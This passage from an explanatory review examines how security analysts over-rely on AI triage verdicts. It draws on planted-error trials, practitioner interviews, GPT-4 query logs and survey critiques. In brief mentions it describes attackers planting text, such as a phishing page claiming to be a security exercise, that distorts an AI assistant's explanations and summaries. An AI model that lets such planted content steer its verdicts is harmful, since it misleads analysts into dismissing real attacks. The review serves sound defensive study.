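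The experiment probably overstates how readily people would follow the chatbot's advice on their own computers. Participants worked on a virtual machine with nothing of their own at risk, and they could not search the web for a second opinion. The instructions for the password task also told them to base their choice on the chatbot's advice, though companies often give employees a similar instruction when introducing an official assistant.

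### Learning from an assistant's mistakes

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people stop following a bad assistant once they have some experience of it. Working alone, participants answered 30 difficult questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant and gave a final answer to each. During the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how much influence the assistant still had.

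| Feedback after each conversation | Persuaded by an assistant that had always been right | Persuaded by an assistant that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer shown | 67% | 21% |
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people learned to resist the bad assistant. Without it, they did not distinguish between the two assistants, and Jones and colleagues treat the remaining difference as no effect. Reliance usually started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Conversations were also more persuasive than the answer alone, which suggests a chat window may encourage more reliance than a label in an alert queue.

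The first experiment used psychology students and asked no questions about security, so the percentages may not apply to analysts. But the need for feedback is a particular problem in triage. If an agent calls a harmless email malicious, the analyst who investigates it discovers the mistake that day. If the agent clears a real attack, the team may find out weeks later or not at all. Analysts could therefore learn to distrust the agent's warnings but keep trusting its clearances, where mistakes are more dangerous.

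A security team can provide some of the missing feedback by telling analysts about every closed alert that later proves to be an attack. Bengio and colleagues also mention proposals for "reliance drills", which are periodic tests of whether an organisation's staff rely too much on AI. A SOC could run one by planting verdicts it knows are wrong and then telling analysts which ones they missed. Bono's trial shows that planted verdicts can measure over-reliance, but he did not test whether telling analysts about their mistakes reduces it.

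### Deciding before seeing the verdict

One way to reduce over-reliance, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they receive advice. An analyst might have to record her own judgement before the tool reveals its verdict, or the tool might wait before showing it. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier experiments found less over-reliance when the recommendation was delayed. The delay can also cause under-reliance, especially among experienced analysts who already distrust AI.

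Committing to an answer first does not fully protect people from wrong advice. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, everyone answered the question and stated their confidence before speaking to the assistant. Without feedback, the consistently wrong assistant still persuaded them 48% of the time. Committing early may have helped somewhat, but the experiments had no comparison group that heard the advice first.

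The larger drawback in triage is time, because the agent no longer saves an analyst the work of reading emails if she has to judge each one before seeing its verdict. The control group in Microsoft's trial also called 35% of the emails the agent had correctly cleared malicious, so an organisation would have to resolve many disagreements in which the agent was right. The method makes more sense for a sample of alerts, or for those where a mistake would do serious damage.

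Analysts who make independent judgements may also benefit from the practice. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. In the CSIRO study, participants' results on phishing emails improved when they worked alone after using the assistant, but each person judged only six emails in total.

### Evidence for and against

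Singh and colleagues built an assistant, ContextBuddy, that gives people no verdict to copy. It helps them decide which information to examine when they investigate an intrusion alert, and shows evidence for and against each possible type of activity.

In a test with 13 people who were not security analysts, classification accuracy improved by 21.1% with ContextBuddy, and the time per alert fell by 24%. The tool also chose which information to show, which may explain some or all of the improvement. The test therefore doesn't establish that presenting both sides reduces over-reliance. To test that, the researchers would have had to compare ContextBuddy with an otherwise identical tool that gave verdicts, including some wrong ones.

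An attacker can still influence this kind of display with a false explanation, such as a claim on a phishing page that the page is part of a security exercise. The display would have to show that the claim came from the page and that nobody had confirmed it.

### Explanations, warnings and effort

Explanations let a person check the reasoning behind a verdict, but the evidence is mixed on whether they reduce over-reliance. Singh and colleagues warn that recommendations with explanations can speed up decisions but may lead to over-reliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a paper on assistants that organisations provide, cites research showing that explanations can reduce over-reliance.

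The difference may depend on whether the explanation makes an error easier to find. In Microsoft's trial, every wrong clearance came with a plausible explanation, and nearly half of the informed analysts missed the attack. The trial had no group that saw only the verdicts, so the explanations may have led more analysts to miss the attack or had little effect. In the CSIRO study, 98% of the phishing assistant's answers referred to specific parts of the email, but some of those answers were wrong.

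General warnings appear to do little, and they don't identify which sentences to check. The paper on organisations' assistants cites a randomised trial in which the warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes failed. It also describes a study of 77 people who worked with a model that the researchers had supplied with plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it most often copied whole paragraphs without trying to understand the task, and some accepted false information even after hesitating.

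Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work or if they viewed AI more favourably. A triage tool creates a similar incentive to accept wrong verdicts if an analyst can accept a clearance with one click but has to open a new investigation and write a justification to reject it.

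## What practitioners report and how they use the tools

Experiments with planted errors show that people sometimes follow a wrong verdict, but they don't measure how much analysts rely on AI in their ordinary work. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 about how SOC staff use language models and what worries them. The participants were seven analysts, nine engineers, three red teamers and six managers or chief information security officers (CISOs), all of whom had used language models.

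The interviews lasted 79 minutes on average. Participants listed possible uses on a virtual whiteboard, placed each on a grid by impact and feasibility, and drew the workflow they wanted. The interviewer then asked them to argue against their own design and to rate five risks.

The researchers labelled each claim as experience-based or envisioned to separate current practice from hopes and fears. For example, one CISO's company already used a language model to train new staff, so claims about that assistant counted as experience-based. If the same CISO predicted a problem, that claim counted as envisioned.

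This separation is less clear in the paper's summary tables, which mark a whole finding as experience-based if even one participant had experienced it. The conference reviewers warned that this can make a use or a problem look more common in practice than it is.

### Help with writing, caution about decisions

Participants described 15 uses and thought writing and summarising were among the most useful and practical. Almost all found language models helpful for summarising threat intelligence, the constant stream of reports about attackers and their methods. One engineer's SOC was testing models for writing incident reports but doubted the quality would satisfy customers. The engineer later said the SOC had put the system into regular use.

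Reports written by AI still need checking. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written entirely by a model often left out critical details or contained errors. When analysts and the model worked together, the summaries could save effort and were easier to read.

Most participants rejected language models for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. Participants often complained that the models lacked information about their organisation. One SOC manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft.

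There were exceptions. The CISO of a company with more than 150,000 employees had automated part of the triage of "impossible traveller" alerts, which flag an account that signs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. One analyst argued that acting too late is riskier than acting wrongly, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. That is a good argument for automating account locks, but it doesn't apply to closing alerts, because nobody may notice if the model closes an alert about a real attack.

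About half the participants blamed unreliable answers on missing context rather than on the model. Thurner and colleagues caution that the participants, who are experts in security but not in language models, may have misjudged the cause. Missing context is certainly part of the problem, but it doesn't explain why the models in Liu and Gao's tests accepted false assurances that were disproved by the code they had been given.

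### From checking every answer to checking few

Over-reliance received the highest risk rating in almost all the interviews, mainly because it could let attacks through. One CISO said the SOC's worries had gone "from chasing ghosts to missed attacks".

The researchers had chosen the five risks in advance: over-reliance, hallucinations (invented or inaccurate answers), bias, data leakage and model drift (a decline in performance as conditions change). They left out prompt injection because they wanted the list to cover consequences rather than attack techniques, although many participants brought up such attacks themselves. The ranking therefore doesn't show that practitioners consider over-reliance worse than prompt injection.

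Participants named seven human factors that lead to over-reliance. The most obvious is time pressure. An analyst with a full queue may accept an answer because she doesn't have ten minutes to check it. Burnout and fatigue can have the same effect even when the queue is short, because she has less energy to read carefully.

Two more factors turn these occasional shortcuts into a habit. Constant use makes people less able to check answers independently (familiarisation), and as their trust grows, they gradually accept answers uncritically (normalisation). One SOC manager described how this could happen. People find that a language model works in daily life, so they use it in the SOC, where it also works. One day they skip the review because that is easier, then they skip it again, until the model is making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing.

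An analyst's own experience may seem to justify this. When mistakes are as rare as they were among the 865 closed emails in the earlier example, her checks will usually find nothing. Each check that finds nothing makes the next one seem less necessary, and skipping it rarely causes a problem she can see.

The remaining factors make an unchecked answer feel safe. Analysts who lack expertise tend to trust suggestions more than senior colleagues do. Presentation bias arises because a model can give a coherent explanation for a wrong answer. Analysts also feel less personally accountable when they share a decision with an AI system, which the researchers call identification.

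The manager was making a prediction, not describing a past event. But a few participants admitted that they don't always check a model's output, and others may have been reluctant to tell a researcher the same. Interviews also can't show how many attacks get through as a result, so trials with planted errors, such as Microsoft's, are better evidence of the effect of a wrong verdict.

Most participants wanted language models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to a person. This would use up some of the time the tools are supposed to save. In Canale's simulation, a stricter rule for closing alerts led to fewer missed attacks but left analysts with more false alarms.

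### Novices and the loss of skill

Junior analysts seem to benefit most from these tools. One engineer's company gave them a knowledge base they could question in ordinary language, which left senior staff more time for other work. The CISO whose company trained staff with a language model said that new employees learned the job much faster, especially at an Indian office with high turnover. In Microsoft's 2024 trial of Security Copilot, novices also gained much more accuracy than professionals did.

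Some participants thought that only experts could reliably spot a model's errors. A novice who asks what an unfamiliar command does may be unable to tell a correct explanation from a plausible wrong one. If she asks the assistant instead of a senior colleague, that colleague loses a chance to notice what she has misunderstood. Participants described having experienced staff check the model's output, but this takes up some of the time the assistant was supposed to save them.

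The risk depends on what a novice asks the assistant. She can compare an explanation of a command with the official documentation, but checking a claim that an alert is harmless is much harder because she has to know what is normal in the organisation. A SOC could therefore let novices use an assistant freely for explanations and have someone experienced review the alerts they want to close.

Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment in which senior and junior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model. The experiment would vary the model's explanations, sources and stated confidence to test which of these lead analysts to accept wrong answers, and whether junior analysts do so more often.

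Novices may also never learn to check a model's work if the model does the tasks that would have taught them how. In another prediction, one analyst compared this to the decline in map reading and feared that SOCs would produce a generation of analysts unable to work without language models. The study of doctors cited by Bengio and colleagues measured a similar loss of skill in medicine, but those doctors had the skill before they began working with AI, and a junior analyst might have less to fall back on.

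### Safeguards recommended and safeguards used

In almost every interview, participants recommended retrieval-augmented generation. In this method, software searches the organisation's own records, such as past incidents and device lists, and gives the relevant passages to the model along with the question. With those records, the SOC manager's model could have identified the nightly transfers as scheduled backups.

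Only one participant, apparently the CISO with the training assistant, reported using it. Many considered adding past incidents to alert triage a promising use, but no participant reported doing so.

The gap was similar for other safeguards:

- Participants proposed fine-tuning, which means training a model further on specialised data, but none had done it. They said that SOCs lack the data and expertise.
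- They recommended running models on the organisation's own machines to prevent leaks, but 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud services in their SOC.
- They wanted clear rules on what staff may enter into a model. One CISO said that employees had got around the rules by forwarding data to their private email accounts and pasting it into ChatGPT.
- Many wanted models to give reasons and sources. One engineer pointed out that a model can argue persuasively for a wrong answer.

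Many customers own security products that don't work well together or that they have never fully set up, which makes it hard to bring the records together for a model. This partly explains why a SOC can recommend retrieval without having its records ready for it.

Some participants also expected over-reliance to do less harm as answers improved, and one engineer said it would not matter at all if a model never made mistakes. But people have less reason to check a model that is nearly always right, so the remaining errors may be harder to catch. Retrieval also can't supply a record of an attack the organisation has never seen.

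### What 45 analysts asked GPT-4

Chat logs don't rely on people to remember and report accurately what they do. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 from May 2023 to March 2024. The analysts worked for eSentire, a company that monitors customers' systems around the clock. eSentire and CSIRO supported the study.

The analysts used GPT-4 in a browser window. The model had no access to the internet or to eSentire's internal systems, and company policy barred the analysts from entering confidential data.

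The most common task was understanding, analysing or writing commands, which made up 31% of queries. Analysts typically pasted in a command and asked what it did. Another 22% of queries were about writing, including requests to correct or improve an incident description, and 11% were about code, scripts and search patterns. Similarly, practitioners told Thurner and colleagues that they valued help with writing and with unfamiliar technical material.

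Use grew from fewer than 10 queries a day in the first months to more than 30 in early 2024. One analyst sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 analysts were light users. Excluding the heaviest user did not change the two most common tasks.

Thirteen analysts stopped using the tool within two months. Most showed no sign of frustration, but three seem to have had a bad experience near the end, such as two wrong answers in a row or a refused request. Two other analysts encountered apparent errors and kept using the tool for months. The logs can't show how analysts responded to errors they did not notice.

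### Explanations or decisions

About 4% of the queries, or roughly 120, asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Among the 950 queries about commands, 3% did, and these came from seven analysts. Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts want evidence and context so they can decide for themselves. They recommend that assistants show the evidence first and leave out labels such as "malicious" or "benign".

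The setup may explain part of this result. GPT-4 had no access to the alert, and analysts could not paste in confidential details, so asking it for a decision would have made little sense in most cases. The analysts were also volunteers who knew the company was logging their questions, and some may have been reluctant to be seen letting GPT-4 decide for them.

An explanation can also influence an analyst's decision when the analyst has not asked for a verdict. GPT-4 often described a command and also pointed out suspicious behaviour, risks and possible next steps. If it described a malicious command as routine maintenance, an analyst might close the alert without asking whether the command was dangerous. The 4% figure therefore describes how analysts phrased their questions and does not show how much the answers influenced them. Singh and colleagues did not systematically analyse the answers.

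Attackers can influence explanations too. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, planted text distorted summaries more often than it distorted formal labels. Analysts who ask only for explanations still make the final decision, but they may base it on the attacker's account.

Showing evidence does not guarantee better decisions either. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a study in which analysts made little use of a tool that explained its results, and the tool did not make them more accurate.

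The logs don't show whether GPT-4 was right, whether the analyst checked its answer elsewhere, or how the case ended. Finding out would require matching each query to the alert and its outcome. The logs also come from one company and a chatbot that responded only when asked, whereas newer triage agents give a verdict whether or not anyone asks. Analysts who use such agents may still prefer explanations, but they have less opportunity to act on that preference.

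### Adoption surveys and their sponsors

Surveys reach more people than interviews do, but many have security vendors as sponsors. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of respondents use AI or machine learning, while only 36% have made it part of a defined SOC workflow. The survey covered 444 practitioners, and its sponsors include the vendor Dataminr. Machine learning has been in security products for years, so the 79% figure doesn't measure how many SOCs use language models.

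Crowley warns that many analysts use AI individually, without consistent checks, and may receive confident answers that nobody has the expertise to challenge. The worry is reasonable, but analysts without a written procedure may still verify every answer, and those with one may follow it carelessly. The SANS Institute, which published the survey, also sells training in the skills that Crowley finds lacking.

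A separate SANS survey of 536 security and IT practitioners found that active use of AI in cybersecurity rose from 50% in 2025 to 78% in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges*. SANS Institute (2026) reports that 63% had seen significant shortcomings when AI detected or responded to threats, up from 45%. The increase may reflect wider use rather than worse tools, since more people were in a position to see them fail. The survey had 14 sponsors, including Microsoft, Google and the security vendors Wiz, Fortinet and Arctic Wolf.

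Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* reports that two-thirds of respondents said AI guidance had misled them at least once in the past year. This counts only people who discovered an error. Someone who followed an assistant's advice to dismiss a real attack, and never learned of the mistake, could truthfully have answered no.

Survey author Matt Bromiley said in Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human* (2026) that practitioners are comfortable letting AI classify threats but much less comfortable letting it confirm that an alert is a real attack. Caution would be more useful when AI dismisses an alert, because a wrongly dismissed attack is less likely to be discovered than a false alarm.

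Executives and analysts also disagree about how much AI helps. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 security professionals for the vendor Exabeam, 71% of executives said AI had significantly improved their teams' productivity, but only 22% of analysts agreed, according to Digitalisation World's *Exabeam research uncovers AI disconnect between security leaders and practitioners*. A survey answered mainly by executives could make the tools look far more successful than one answered by the people who use them.

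Cybersensus' *AI in the SOC Is Everywhere and Delivering Almost Nothing* describes a 2026 survey of about 200 SOCs in which 10% reported excellent value from AI and 19% good value. The headline is exaggerated, because the remaining 71% includes both SOCs that reported some value and SOCs that reported none. By contrast, BetaNews' *AI moves from optional to essential in cybersecurity, according to new findings* reports that all of the nearly 500 respondents to a survey by the vendor Abnormal AI called AI the SOC's top business priority. Such unanimity more likely reflects the question or the choice of respondents than the views of the whole profession.

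### Pressure to adopt

Earlier studies found that SOCs were slow to adopt AI because they doubted its reliability. Thurner and colleagues heard the same doubts, but many of their participants were willing to adopt language models anyway. These participants feared falling behind competitors and argued that defenders have to keep pace with attackers who use the same technology. One engineer at a managed security provider said the pressure to adopt was immense and there was no turning back.

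The volunteers for a study about language models may have been more enthusiastic than their colleagues, and most came from Western Europe. But the workload they described is common. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) cites SANS's 2025 survey, in which two-thirds of SOC teams could not keep up with their alerts. Such a team may have to choose between an imperfect AI verdict and not looking at the alert at all.

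These teams have the strongest reason to adopt AI but the least time to check its work. If an assistant saves an analyst two hours a shift and her manager fills them with more alerts, she has no more time for checking than before. A SOC could reserve part of the saved time for reviewing a sample of closed alerts. It would also have to decide in advance who is responsible for a missed attack. One CISO asked whether that would be the analyst, the SOC manager, the CISO or the vendor, and expected customers to want accountability whichever technology had made the mistake.
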